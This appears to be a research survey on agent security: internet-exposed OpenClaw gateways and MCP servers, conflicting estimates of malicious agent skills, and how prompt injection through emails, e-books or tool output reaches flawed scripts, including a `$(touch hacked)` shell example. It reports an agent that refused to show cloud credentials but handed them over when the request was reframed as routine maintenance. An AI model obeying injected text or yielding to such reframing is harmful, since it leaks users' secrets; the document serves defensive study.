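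The 24 unchanged files are consistent with people keeping what they start with. Many harnesses have a command that writes a first version of the instruction file, and dos Santos and colleagues suspect that the 24 projects never revised that version. A single recorded change doesn't prove that a command wrote the file. But none of the projects was dormant, and two had made more than 1,500 later changes to their code without changing the instructions.

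### Agents and tool servers open to the internet

Some mistakes are visible from outside. OpenClaw's gateway normally listens only to the machine it runs on, but many people have made it reachable from the internet, often because they run it on a rented server. Counts of these gateways vary enormously:

| Date in 2026 | Who counted | OpenClaw systems reachable |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 |
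| Reported 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 28,663 addresses |
| Reported 12 February | SecurityScorecard | More than 135,000 |
| Late March | Reports cited in *ASTELD* | About 500,000 |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys data | 63,070 |
| July | Censys | More than 54,000 control panels |

The first figure comes from Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, which found that the number had grown from about 1,000 in less than a week. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported the first count by SecurityScorecard, a security rating company. *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk* (Constantinescu, 2026) reported the second count and called it a sharp jump from counts published earlier the same day. Much of the jump probably came from a wider search, since tens of thousands of people are unlikely to have installed OpenClaw in a few hours.

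*ASTELD* (2026), a system for classifying agents, cites the figure of about 500,000 and says that attackers could directly exploit more than 15,000 of those systems. Within days, *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), a post on the security blog CyberDesserts, arrived at about an eighth of that figure. It explains that some scanners recognise a program by several features of its replies, while others count only services that give the program's name. Counts from the two methods can differ by a factor of 1,000 on the same day.

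CyberDesserts also concludes that exposure fell by about half between February and the end of March. That is possible, but the conclusion comes from comparing SecurityScorecard's number with one based on Censys data. The three counts based on Censys data show a rise after January and a slightly lower number in July. These counts also used different searches, so the small decline may not be real.

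The July figure comes from Sabin (2026), *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*. Censys also found nearly 114,000 reachable copies of n8n, a program for connecting agents to other services. About 77,000 of them ran versions with at least one recently disclosed critical vulnerability. Sabin notes that the scan doesn't show whether an attacker could exploit these systems.

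A reachable control panel may still require a login. In January, most of the OpenClaw panels that Censys found required an access token. OpenClaw's *Network exposure* states that the gateway will no longer start on an outside network unless the user has set up a login. To get in, an attacker would need the token, a weak password or a flaw in the program.

Sources disagree about how far OpenClaw's defaults are to blame. SiliconANGLE reported that OpenClaw accepts connections on every network interface as soon as it is installed, but Censys reported in January that it listens locally by default. The accounts probably differ because the default depends on where OpenClaw runs. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, the gateway listens locally by default on an ordinary machine. In a container, a package that isolates a program together with everything it needs to run, it listens on 0.0.0.0, which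 means every interface, because otherwise nothing outside the container could connect to it. *GLITCH* (2022) lists this address among its infrastructure smells.

A gateway that listens on 0.0.0.0 inside a container can be reached from the internet only if the user also opens a port from the container to the outside and no firewall blocks the traffic. Docker, a common program for running containers, sends this traffic through its own rules, so a user who blocks incoming connections in the usual Linux firewall may wrongly believe the gateway is private.

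MCP servers have a similar problem because the protocol doesn't require a login. That is usually fine for a server that only one developer's harness can reach. Censys began looking for MCP services on the internet on 24 April 2026 and had found 12,520 by 28 April and more than 21,000 by 6 May. Some of that increase must come from the scanner finding services that were already online. About 90 servers advertised tools with names such as `run_command`, but Censys never tried to use any tool, and at least one alarming server was probably a decoy set up to attract attackers.

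*The risk hiding behind exposed MCP servers*, by the security company Wiz, reports that 80% of the cloud environments the company examined contained MCP, and about one in six of those had a server reachable from the internet. Wiz also called some of the exposed servers' tools. About 70% of the exposed servers listed all their tools to an anonymous caller, about 42% returned real data, and about 10% gave access to a sensitive system. One returned a named person's retirement-account balance without requiring a login.

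The 10% figure is a better guide to danger than the 70% figure, because some servers, such as a public weather service, are meant to be open to anyone. A server becomes dangerous when it holds a password for a private system and uses it on behalf of anyone who sends a request. If Dana's company put its issue-tracker server online this way, a stranger could read the company's tickets without stealing Dana's password.

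Wiz partly blames old software, because nearly all the servers it found used the first version of the protocol, which had no standard login method. But Censys found that 89.4% of the servers in its sample used the March 2025 version. The samples differ, but the scanners may also have affected the results, because an MCP server normally uses the version a client proposes if it supports that version. Updating would not be enough, because login is still optional in the newer version.

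### Signs of harm

These studies count lines in files or machines that respond to a scanner. The counts don't measure actual harm, because an attacker may never exploit an unsafe setting.

SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed OpenClaw systems to earlier breach activity, according to SiliconANGLE. That is about 2% of the addresses in SecurityScorecard's first count. This doesn't show that attackers got in through OpenClaw, because they could have broken into the same machine or network by another route.

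Attackers appear to be looking for OpenClaw installations. According to CyberDesserts, GreyNoise, a company that monitors internet scanning, saw 9,993 IP addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port on 31 March and classed 3,282 of them as malicious. Other programs use the same port, so these scans weren't necessarily aimed at OpenClaw.

Wiz researchers obtained temporary credentials for the owners' cloud accounts from a small number of exposed MCP servers. One server passed requests to an agent, which refused to show the credentials when asked directly but retrieved them when the researchers described the task as routine maintenance.

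A real attack like this could be hard to notice. The server uses its own stored password for every caller, so the private system behind it receives a valid request and records no failed login. Wiz warns that a malicious call looks almost the same as a legitimate one, and many owners don't keep logs of what callers asked an agent to do. The lack of confirmed break-ins in these studies is therefore only weak evidence that few have happened.

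## Why do estimates of dangerous skills range from under 1% to nearly half?

Published figures for dangerous skills are hard to compare because researchers disagree about what to count. Some count every skill that has an unpinned package, while others count only skills that two people have examined and judged to be attacks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported in *Agent Skills in the Wild* that 26.1% of skills had at least one vulnerability. Snyk (2026), which sells security scanners, found some flaw in more than a third. In *Context Matters*, Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) collected the alert rates of three marketplaces, the highest of which was 46.8%, but concluded that only 0.52% of a sample of serious alerts still looked suspicious.

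| Figure | Share of what | What it counts | Date of the data | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 46.8% | Skills on ClawHub | Alerts from the marketplace's scanners | March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 23% | Skills on Skills.sh | Alerts from the marketplace's scanners | March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
| 6% | Skills on SkillsDirectory | Alerts from the marketplace's scanner | March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |
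| 36.8% | 3,984 skills from ClawHub and Skills.sh | Any flaw under Snyk's eight rules | February 2026 | Snyk |
| 13.4% | The same 3,984 skills | At least one critical flaw | February 2026 | Snyk |
| 26.1% | 31,132 skills from skills.rest and skillsmp.com | At least one of 14 risky patterns | December 2025 | Liu and colleagues |
| 0.52% | 2,887 serious alerts on skills in GitHub projects | Alerts that still looked suspicious in context | March 2026 | Holzbauer and colleagues |

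### A definition that includes honest mistakes

Liu and colleagues collected 42,447 skills about two months after Claude Code introduced the format. They removed duplicates, very short skills and skills in other languages than English. Another 7,353 had already disappeared from GitHub, and some of those may have been malicious skills that somebody had caught. An automated pipeline examined the remaining 31,132:

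1. A static scanner searched the instructions and scripts for risky patterns, and a tool called LLM Guard checked the text for signs such as invisible characters and embedded passwords.
2. If either raised an alert, the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet read the whole skill and judged whether the risk was real.
3. The model needed more confidence to overrule the static scanner than to confirm an alert, so doubtful cases tended to stay in the count.

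The pipeline flagged 8,126 skills for at least one of 14 patterns in four groups. A skill can appear in several groups.

| Group | Patterns | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Overriding the user's instructions, hiding instructions, telling the agent to send data out, subtly steering its decisions | 0.7% |
| Data exfiltration | Sending data to a fixed outside address, collecting environment variables, searching for sensitive files, leaking the conversation | 13.3% |
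| Privilege escalation | Asking for excessive permissions, using administrator rights, reading stored credentials | 11.8% |
| Supply chain | Leaving dependencies unpinned, downloading and running outside scripts, obfuscating code | 7.4% |

Liu and colleagues use the word "vulnerability" for malicious code, careless code and patterns that are merely risky. They acknowledge that their method can't reliably tell these apart. Dana's invoice-checking skill would probably be among the 26.1% because it has unpinned packages and a broad preapproval, and a skill that steals passwords would count the same way.

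Liu and colleagues sorted the flagged skills by severity. About half of them, or 12.8% of all skills, had only low-severity patterns such as unpinned dependencies. Another 8.1% had a medium-severity pattern, such as sending data to an outside address, and 5.2% had a high-severity one. Liu and colleagues describe the high tier as likely malicious, but they assigned severity by pattern, so any skill that downloads and runs an outside script is in that tier, even if the script is a well-known program's official installer. When reviewers examined the 87 skills that looked most dangerous, they found clear signs of malice in only 23, so 5.2% is much too high as an estimate of malicious skills.

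The pipeline was fairly accurate by its own definition of a vulnerability. Two researchers labelled 200 skills by hand and found 63 with a vulnerability. The pipeline caught 52 of these (82.5% recall) and raised eight false alarms, so 86.7% of its alerts were correct (precision). A correct alert means only that the skill contains one of the patterns. Allowing for errors and for changes in the model's answers between runs, Liu and colleagues put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%.

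Skills with scripts were flagged more often than skills made only of instructions (40.6% compared with 24.2%). The odds ratio is 2.12, where the odds are flagged skills divided by unflagged ones. The paper also describes this as "2.12× more likely", but the rates differ by a factor of about 1.7. Part of the difference is expected because several of the patterns occur mainly in code.

The definition works worst for security tools. In a smaller sample that Liu and colleagues sorted by purpose, the pipeline flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills. A skill that tests a company's defences has to look for exposed passwords, and so does a skill built to steal them. Reviewers judged that 68.3% of the flagged security skills were behaving as security tools should, and excluding those reduces the rate to about 21.4%.

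### Flaws and abilities in Snyk's count

Snyk's eight rules cover a similar mixture. The three critical rules cover hidden or deceptive instructions, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Two others cover exposed secrets and careless handling of credentials. The remaining three are of medium severity, and two of them flag things that a skill may be meant to do. One flags skills that fetch content written by outsiders (17.7% of ClawHub's skills), and the other flags skills with direct access to money (8.7%). Users should know about both, but access to money isn't a defect in a skill designed to pay bills.

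Snyk's report is headlined "Prompt Injection in 36%, 1467 Malicious Payloads", but 1,467 is its count of skills with a flaw of any kind. The rule for prompt injection matched 2.6% of ClawHub's skills, and Snyk's staff confirmed 76 malicious skills, or 1.9% of the sample. The staff reviewed "hundreds of skills" and may not have reached all 534 with critical flaws, so the unconfirmed ones aren't necessarily false alarms.

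Snyk argues that its critical rules are reliable because they raised no alerts on the top 100 skills on Skills.sh. But a scanner that wrongly flags 3% of harmless skills would have about a one in twenty chance of passing that test, and would raise almost 120 false alarms in a sample the size of Snyk's. Popular skills may also be less likely than obscure ones to trigger false alarms.

### Scanners that flag different skills

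Holzbauer and colleagues gathered the largest collection of the three, 238,180 distinct skills from ClawHub, Skills.sh, SkillsDirectory and GitHub. They compared the marketplaces' own scanners with two they ran themselves, Cisco's Skill Scanner and a check based on GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | Flagged on ClawHub | Flagged on Skills.sh |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw's own scanner | 41.9% | Not used |
| VirusTotal | 36.2% | Not used |
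| Gen Agent Trust Hub | Not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | Not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | Not used | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.3 check | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

The marketplaces' own figures make ClawHub look twice as dangerous as Skills.sh. Cisco's scanner found a much smaller difference between the two, so much of the gap probably comes from the marketplaces' choice of scanners.

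The scanners also rarely agreed on which skills to flag. Five of them examined the same 27,111 skills on Skills.sh. At least one scanner flagged 8,402 skills, or 31%, but 6,032 of those were flagged by only one. All five flagged 33 skills, or 0.12%. The same data could therefore yield an estimate of 31% or 0.12%, depending on how many scanners have to agree.

Counting repositories instead of skills raises the figures again. On Skills.sh, the marketplace's scanners flagged 19.3% of skills, but 45.9% of repositories contained at least one flagged skill. Among repositories with widely installed skills, the share was 61.4%. A repository with 50 skills has 50 chances to trigger an alert, so large and popular repositories look worse by this measure even if their authors are more careful.

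Some of the disagreement is reasonable, because the scanners look for different things. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), by a team from OpenClaw and NVIDIA, compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills at the end of May. NVIDIA's own scanner, SkillSpector, looks for excessive authority and undisclosed behaviour, and flagged 48.7% of the skills. VirusTotal, which combines the results of some seventy antivirus engines, flagged 7.7%.

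ClawHub's final verdict comes from a language model that considers the scanners' results and other information. The verdict was "malicious" for only 206 skills (0.3%), of which VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector 14. Another 37.8% of skills received the verdict "suspicious", which Koc and colleagues explain as advice to review the skill before trusting it. Counting both verdicts as "dangerous" gives 38.1%, but for nearly all of those skills ClawHub only advises a review.

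Users may not notice this distinction. Koc and colleagues call SkillSpector's findings "advisory risk signals", but the scanner also gives advice on installation. Yang, Ying and colleagues (2026) found in *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* that SkillSpector advised against installing 45.8% of the ClawHub skills whose reports they collected.

Yang and colleagues also traced 2,790 mistaken findings to their causes to learn why scanners block harmless skills. The most common cause, at 36%, was access to credentials or local data. One scanner blocked a skill for making phone calls because it sent its access key to the phone service that had issued it, which is how logging in normally works. Another 19% came from code that would be dangerous if an attacker controlled its input, but in nearly all of these cases the input was local or the scanner had misread the text.

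A scanner can flag a skill that has a vulnerability but isn't malicious. *SkillSecurer* (2026) describes a scan of 130 probably harmless skills that flagged 45 of them and produced 87 separate findings. Human reviewers confirmed 74 of the findings as vulnerabilities and none as signs of malice. All 45 flagged skills would therefore count as false positives in a study of malicious skills, but most of the findings would count as correct in a study of vulnerabilities.

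### How 2,887 alerts became 15

Scanners usually read a skill on its own, but most skills are part of a larger project. A skill that reads cloud passwords therefore looks alarming even when it is an ordinary part of a tool for managing cloud servers. Holzbauer and colleagues tested how many alerts the surrounding project would explain.

They began with 8,153 pairs of a skill and a repository where both Cisco's scanner and the GPT-5.3 check had rated the skill a serious risk. They excluded ClawHub, because its skills came without a GitHub repository, and skills in a repository's top folder. They drew 3,000 of the remaining pairs at random and could download 2,887. A language model then read up to 200 lines of the skill and the project's introduction, along with parts of up to three other files. It judged whether the skill suited the project and whether the project looked malicious.

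About 72% of the skills matched the subject of their project at least moderately well. Only 15 pairs, or 0.52%, remained suspicious.

This is a share of serious alerts on skills with a repository, so it can't be applied to all skills. Doing so would give about 1,240 suspicious skills in the whole collection, a number the study doesn't support. Excluding ClawHub also matters, because other researchers have confirmed hundreds of malicious skills there.

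The rule for counting a pair as suspicious was also narrow. The skill had to match its project, the project had to look suspicious, and it could not be a security tool. This rule would have missed a malicious skill that an attacker had put in an unrelated, harmless project. In 4.2% of the pairs, the skill and repository didn't match well or the project was new and little used. Counting those pairs as suspicious would have made Holzbauer and colleagues' result at least eight times as high.

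### Does a plausible repository prove innocence?

Two researchers manually checked 20 repositories from the flagged set. Eighteen were still available, and the researchers judged all of them harmless. This supports the view that most alerts don't indicate malice. But finding no malicious repositories in a sample of 18 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 15%, so the check can't confirm a figure as low as 0.52%.

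Holzbauer and colleagues acknowledge that a skilled attacker could build a convincing repository and hide the harmful part elsewhere. The model read only a few hundred lines of each project, and an attacker can have a coding agent write a sensible introduction and working code in minutes. The xz backdoor is a harder case, because the project was real and the attacker had contributed useful work to it for two years.

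Repository context can also show only whether a skill is meant to do harm. Dana's skill would fit perfectly in a repository of bookkeeping tools, but it would still run any command that a supplier hid in the name on an invoice.

The method cost about one cent per skill and is still useful for deciding what to examine first in a marketplace with thousands of alerts. Using it to approve skills without any further check would be a mistake.

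### Abandoned repositories

A repository can also look trustworthy because an honest person built it and then left. The installation tools of Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory both download skills from GitHub by owner and project name, so an attacker could take over an abandoned name. Bloom later reported a similar flaw in npm's trusted publishing.

To test this safely, Holzbauer and colleagues registered abandoned usernames and typed in the old repository names without creating the repositories. GitHub's response showed whether an attacker could have taken the name. Seven repositories were open to takeover, and the marketplaces listed 121 skills from them, 77 on Skills.sh and 44 on SkillsDirectory. The affected skills on Skills.sh had a median of 25 downloads, although one had 2,032.

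Seven is a minimum, because the researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars. They have kept the usernames so nobody else can use them. They also recommended that the marketplaces distribute skills directly, as ClawHub does.

None of the percentages for dangerous skills includes this problem. A scanner could read all 121 skills and correctly find nothing wrong, because the danger is in what the link may deliver later.

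### Why most alerts are false when malice is rare

Even an accurate scanner produces mostly false alarms if very few skills are malicious. Suppose a marketplace has 10,000 skills and 1% of them, or 100, are malicious. Yang and colleagues tested six scanners on 886 malicious and 591 harmless skills. The best overall was skill-vetter, which is itself a skill that guides an agent through a review. Using the model Qwen3.6, it caught 93.0% of the malicious skills and wrongly blocked 6.3% of the harmless ones. Cisco's Skill Scanner, with the same model, caught 95.1% and wrongly blocked 17.8%. In the imagined marketplace, they would produce these results:

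| | skill-vetter | Cisco's Skill Scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious skills caught, out of 100 | 93 | 95 |
| Harmless skills blocked, out of 9,900 | 624 | 1,762 |
| Total alerts | 717 | 1,857 |
| False alerts | 87% | 95% |

The general formula is:

share of false alerts = (1 − p) × f ÷ [p × r + (1 − p) × f]

In the test by Yang and colleagues, only 4% of alerts from the scanner skill-vetter were false, because 60% of the test skills were malicious. If only 0.1% of skills were malicious, and the scanner caught the same share of them and wrongly blocked the same share of harmless skills, more than 98% of its alerts would be false.

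In this example, Cisco's scanner flags almost 19% of the marketplace's skills, although only 1% are malicious. It flagged similar shares on Skills.sh (14%) and ClawHub (17%). High alert rates can therefore be expected even if malicious skills are rare.

The same arithmetic raises Liu and colleagues' estimate only slightly, from 26.1% to 26.5%. Their pipeline wrongly flagged 5.8% of the skills without a vulnerability and missed 17.5% of those with one, but these errors nearly cancel out when about a quarter of all skills are vulnerable. If vulnerable skills were as rare as malicious ones, false alarms alone would produce a rate of almost 6%.

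If the two scanners' mistakes were unrelated, blocking only the skills that both flag would catch 88 of the 100 malicious skills and block only about 111 harmless ones. But both often flag harmless uses of credentials, so they would make many of the same mistakes. A real marketplace also has many skills that are well-meant but risky or whose purpose is unclear. Yang and colleagues left these out, so the real share of false alarms about malice could be higher than in the table.

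Reducing false alarms usually means missing more attacks. ClawHub's rule-based scanner blocked none of the harmless skills in the test, but it caught only 7.4% of the malicious ones. *MalSkills* (2026) reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in three marketplaces that already performed security checks.

### How many skills have people confirmed as malicious?

Several teams used scanners only to narrow the search, then examined the candidates by hand. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up to the study that produced the 26.1% estimate, by some of the same researchers. *From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) covers ClawHub, and *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) covers three marketplaces.

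| Study | Skills | Candidates | Confirmed malicious | Share of all skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 3,984 | 534 with critical flaws | 76 | 1.9% |
| *From Instructions to Exploits* | 66,157 | 2,473 | 627 | 0.95% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 | 4,287 | 157 | 0.16% |
| Etteib and colleagues | 134,934 | 359 | 131 | 0.10% |

*ClawdPwned*, an audit of 2,556 ClawHub skills, identified 49 as likely malicious, which is also 1.9%.

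These results are much closer together than the scanners' alert rates, but they still differ by a factor of almost 20. One reason is that some teams checked more thoroughly than others. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran every candidate in an isolated environment with fake passwords, and confirmed a skill only if it misbehaved there and two reviewers agreed that it was malicious. Each run lasted at most 60 seconds, so the test would have missed a skill that waited longer to misbehave, and the team calls its count of 157 a lower bound.

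Etteib and colleagues set their detector to raise an alert only when its confidence was very high. In lab tests, this setting produced no false alarms but caught only about half of the malicious skills. Reviewers also couldn't determine whether 121 of the 359 candidates were malicious. If all of those were, the share of malicious skills would rise from 0.10% to 0.19%.

Experts can also disagree about skills that other experts have confirmed as malicious. Yang and colleagues re-examined the 157 skills from the study by Liu, Chen and colleagues and agreed that 95 were malicious. They judged 34 harmless and classed the other 28 as risky or unclear. The marketplaces' removal of all 157 is weak evidence of malice, though Liu, Chen and colleagues took it as independent support for their labels. A marketplace has little to lose by deleting an obscure skill that researchers have reported.

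An estimate can depend more on its date than on its method. On ClawHub in April 2026, two publishers had uploaded 552 of the 627 confirmed malicious skills. Without them, the share of malicious skills would have been about 0.11% instead of 0.95%. By mid-July, ClawHub had removed all of the two publishers' malicious skills. A single attacker with an automated publishing script can therefore multiply a marketplace's rate of malicious skills within weeks, and a moderator can reverse the increase just as quickly.

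### Which figure answers which question?

The confirmed counts are the best guide to the chance that a skill picked at random is a deliberate attack. They suggest a chance between 0.1% and 2%, depending on the marketplace and the month. They count listings, not installations, so they don't measure the share of users who have installed a malicious skill.

Liu and colleagues' 26.1% is a reasonable estimate of how many skills deserve a closer look before installation. Snyk's 36.8% is a similar estimate based on a broader list of concerns. The 46.8% for ClawHub mainly indicates how often its users would have seen a warning in March 2026, and how much work it would take to investigate every warning. The 0.52% estimates how many serious alerts about skills in GitHub projects will still look suspicious after a quick check of the project.

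A company worried about honest mistakes needs a different count, the number of skills with an exploitable flaw. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide the closest available figure in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*. They checked scanner alerts by hand and confirmed such a flaw in the code of 315 of ClawHub's 48,682 skills, or about 0.6%.

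## What changes when an agent, not a developer, runs the flawed code?

A programmer who uses a library writes the code that calls it and can check what data goes in. With a skill, the agent does this work. In Dana's case, it takes four steps:

1. It chooses the invoice-checking skill because the description matches her request.
2. It writes the command that starts the script, using her request, the instructions in `SKILL.md` and anything else it has read, such as a supplier's email.
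3. It runs the command on her computer with her permissions.
4. It adds the script's output to the model's context, where the output can affect what the agent does next.

The second step changes the most. A carelessly written script may be safe for years if only its author runs it, because the author has no reason to type an attack into it. An agent might copy hostile text from an email into the script's input, but the flaw does no harm unless that text reaches the flawed code.

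### An honest author and a hostile email

Li and colleagues tested how often that can happen, using all 48,682 skills that ClawHub listed in March 2026. They assumed an honest skill author and an attacker who controls only some outside content, such as a web page, document or email. The attacker can read the skill's public code but can't change the skill, the marketplace, the user's request or the model. The attacker aims to run code or read passwords on the user's machine.

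Only 44.3% of the skills contained code. Automated detectors searched for four problems: dependencies with known CVEs, skills whose own scripts handle the agent's input dangerously, risky installation instructions, and scripts that print passwords. One researcher then reviewed all 3,428 cases flagged by the four main detectors, and a second independently labelled a random sample of 150 cases for each detector.

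The two researchers agreed almost perfectly about dependencies (kappa 0.96) but less well about flaws in the skills' own code (0.62). More than half of those disagreements were over whether the agent or the person running the skill sets an input. The detectors also missed some flaws, so the counts are minimums. When the team later extended the code scan to two more types of JavaScript file, it confirmed 32 flawed skills beyond the original 315.

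### Dependencies that were out of date on the first day

Li and colleagues could check dependencies only in the 3,188 skills that came with a Python requirements file or an npm lockfile. The scanner determined exact dependency versions for nearly all of these skills, and 1,555 of those it resolved (49.6%) used at least one dependency version with a known CVE.

Of the 1,555 skills, 78.3% already had at least one publicly known CVE when they were published. These CVEs had been public for a median of 676 days, and a fixed version was almost always available. In npm, by contrast, Li and colleagues cite a figure of 93% for CVEs that entered projects before disclosure.

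The difference between skills and npm is real but smaller than it looks from those two percentages, because one old CVE among dozens is enough to put a skill in the 78.3%. Counting each combination of skill and CVE separately gives 58.5%, compared with about 7% for npm. Also, when an author named a package without a version, the scanner had to choose one. Among skills whose authors had pinned a vulnerable version, 57.1% were vulnerable from the start.

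Five authors had published their skills with lists from `pip freeze`, a Python command that lists every package installed on a machine with its exact version, whether or not the current project needs it. These lists contained 85.8% of all the vulnerable Python pins. One author had copied the same 127-line list into 40 skills.

Six months later, 55% of the affected skills had a new version, but 88.7% of the original warnings still applied. Skill authors had upgraded or removed the vulnerable dependency in only 1.7% of cases.

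### From 496 skills to 15

A skill that lists a vulnerable package may never use it. Li and colleagues found 21,012 combinations of a skill and a CVE in one of its dependencies. In 9,239 of them, the skill never loaded the package, and in another 6,634, only the author's development tools or tests needed it. In the remaining 5,139, or 24%, the skill loaded the package when it ran.

Most packages contain many functions, and a CVE usually affects only one or two. The researchers therefore recorded which function each CVE affected and what input would trigger it, then checked whether the agent's input could reach that function. It could in 47 of the 1,555 skills (3.0%).

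The first column below shows these results applied to 1,000 skills whose dependencies a scanner can read, and the second to 1,000 skills picked at random from ClawHub, most of which list no dependencies.

| | Per 1,000 skills with readable dependencies | Per 1,000 ClawHub skills |
|---|---|---|
| A dependency has a known CVE | 496 | 32 |
| The CVE was public when the author published the skill | 388 | 25 |
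| The skill loads the vulnerable package when it runs | 200 | 13 |
| The agent's input can reach the flawed function | 15 | 1 |
| The skill's own code has a confirmed, exploitable flaw | Not reported | 6 |

A composition scanner would correctly flag 496 of the first 1,000 skills, but in 481 of them the agent's input can't reach the flaws. Across ClawHub, a skill is about six times as likely to have an exploitable flaw in its own code as to have a reachable flaw in a dependency.

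Several of the 47 reachable flaws would also do little damage because they only make a program crash or hang, which is serious for a public website but minor in a script that an agent runs once. Li and colleagues judged that only five of the 47 were of the types most relevant to agents, such as flaws that let an attacker run code or read files outside the permitted folder.

Dana's skill would be one of the 15, because its script opens suppliers' PDFs with the flawed `pdfpeek`.

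### Flaws in the authors' own code

Li and colleagues tested what happens when hostile input arrives by setting up 40 of the flagged cases in a sandbox and giving each a harmless test payload.

| Type of flaw | Cases | Payload took effect |
|---|---|---|
| The skill's own code runs the input as code or as a command | 21 | 21 |
| The skill's own code puts the input in a database query | 1 | 0 |
| The skill prints a password | 4 | 3 |
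| A dependency has a known CVE | 14 | 0 |

The payload succeeded against 21 of the 22 flaws in the skills' own code. It failed only on the database query, where a check rejected it. Four of the 40 cases had a defence, such as a restricted version of Python's `eval`, and the researchers got past each one with input designed for it.

A skill's own script receives the agent's input directly, so its flaws are much easier to reach than those inside a library. But the researchers chose the 40 cases to cover different types of flaw and delivered the payload themselves. The result therefore shows how weak the scripts are once an attack reaches them, but does not measure how often a model would pass an attack to them.

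One skill on ClawHub shows how an author can create such a flaw while building a useful feature. The skill sends excerpts from an e-book to a language model, asks it to write a Python function that finds the chapters, and then runs the function. An attacker could hide an instruction in the book that tells the model to add harmful code. If the function fails, the skill sends the error to the model and asks for another function, up to three more times, which gives the attack more chances to succeed.

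In 81 of the flagged skills, `SKILL.md` contains instructions for the agent to pass text from the user or from outside content to the vulnerable script. That is 9.6% of the flagged skills that have a `SKILL.md`, compared with 4.1% of unflagged skills.

A successful attack could often steal secrets as well as crash a script. Of 264 skills with a confirmed flaw in their own code, 46% had code that both read a secret and used the network, so a single injected command could find a password and send it over the network.

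### Why the attack usually ran before the skill did

Li and colleagues next let a model decide what to pass on. They randomly selected 200 of the skills that the code scanner had flagged, including many that the human reviewers had cleared. The agent used GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and ran its commands through Bash, a standard command-line program on Linux and macOS. The researchers placed a payload in the content the agent would read and, in half of the trials, added an instruction to pass the text on unchanged.

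The payload ran in 97 of the 200 skills (48.5%). In 95 of those, however, the agent had written the command in a way that triggered the payload before the skill started.

Suppose a travel skill tells the agent to fill in the name of a city, and an attacker's email gives the destination as `$(touch hacked)`. The agent copies this into its command:

```
python3 trips.py $(touch hacked)
```

Bash treats anything inside `$( )` as a separate command and runs it first. In this example, it creates an empty file called `hacked` before starting `trips.py`. A real attacker would use a more harmful command. If the agent had put single quotes around the destination, Bash would have treated it as plain text, unless the attacker had included a single quote in it.

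The attack works even if the script has no flaws. The reviewers had cleared the code of 56 of the 97 affected skills.

To measure the shell's contribution, the researchers reran the 97 skills with two different tools. The payload ran in 92 skills when the agent used Bash, but in only 10 when it used a tool that starts a program directly and passes each argument as plain text. In those 10, the skill's own flaw was enough to run the payload. The agent's shell therefore accounts for nearly all of the difference between 48.5% (97 of the original 200 skills) and 5.0% (10 of 200).

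| What happened | Skills with a confirmed flaw (70) | Skills the reviewers had cleared (130) |
|---|---|---|
| Payload ran through the skill's own flaw | 10 | 0 |
| Payload ran, but not through the skill's flaw | 31 | 56 |
| Input reached the risky code, but a missing package stopped it | 13 | 5 |
| A check in the skill blocked the payload | 3 | 15 |
| The agent never got the input to the risky code | 13 | 54 |

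For skills that are actually flawed, the better figure is 10 out of 70, or 14%. This is a minimum, because the researchers did not install the missing packages and retry those skills. The table also supports their manual review, since none of the 130 cleared skills had a flaw that the agent could exploit.

Dana's script has the less common problem. The agent gives `check.py` only the name of a PDF file, and the script itself builds the unsafe command. The agent's shell never handles the dangerous text, so changing how the agent starts programs would not protect her.

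The rates depend heavily on the model. In an earlier trial with 18 skills, GPT-4o mini tended to clean up ordinary text such as city names, which removed the payload in all nine attempts that used such text. It passed on web addresses and dates unchanged, and an explicit instruction in the hostile content could stop it from cleaning up text. The larger GPT-4o, tested on only five skills, refused values that were obviously code.

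Both models are far weaker than those in current coding agents. A newer model may quote its arguments correctly or recognise the attack, and a harness may ask the user before running the command, so the 48.5% should not be read as an estimate for Claude Code or Codex today. But any agent that copies outside text into a shell command shares the underlying weakness, because it has to quote that text correctly every time.

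### What comes back to the model

A script can also leak a password by printing it, because the harness puts the script's output in the model's context. A later prompt injection could then instruct the agent to send the password elsewhere. Li and colleagues flagged 433 skills with signs of this problem but confirmed only 22. A sample of less obvious cases suggested about 125 more. Most of the false alarms came from scripts that printed something harmless, such as the name of a password setting or a partly hidden value.

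A vulnerability in a dependency can have similar effects. In *Characterizing Security Effects of OSS Vulnerabilities in Agent Systems*, Ji, Wei and colleagues (2026) studied 52 known vulnerabilities in MCP servers, agent tools and their dependencies. For each one, they created a task, an input and an environment that met the conditions for triggering the flaw, then ran an agent on the task and followed the consequences.

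The flaw took effect in 51 of the 52 cases. In 32 of them, the consequence reached the model, for example as the contents of a file that the tool should not have opened. In another 15, it got into the tool's result, but the harness removed or lost it before it reached the model, for instance by blanking out a field or dropping an image. In the other four, it stayed on the machine or in an outside system and did not appear in the tool's result.

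An effect that never appears in the model's context can still be serious. If a tool overwrites a file and then reports success, neither the agent nor a user reading the conversation will notice anything wrong.

Ji and colleagues supplied the exact input that each flaw needed, so a high success rate was to be expected. Their 98% figure therefore does not mean that 98% of vulnerable dependencies endanger agents. They say they did not estimate how often normal use would trigger the flaws. Their 51 cases show what can happen once a flaw is triggered, whereas the 3.0% from Li and colleagues concerns how often the agent's input can reach the flawed code at all.

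A second experiment by Ji and colleagues began with ordinary software instead of chosen vulnerabilities. They installed five harnesses, including Goose and OpenCode, and scanned all their dependencies:

| Stage | Count |
|---|---|
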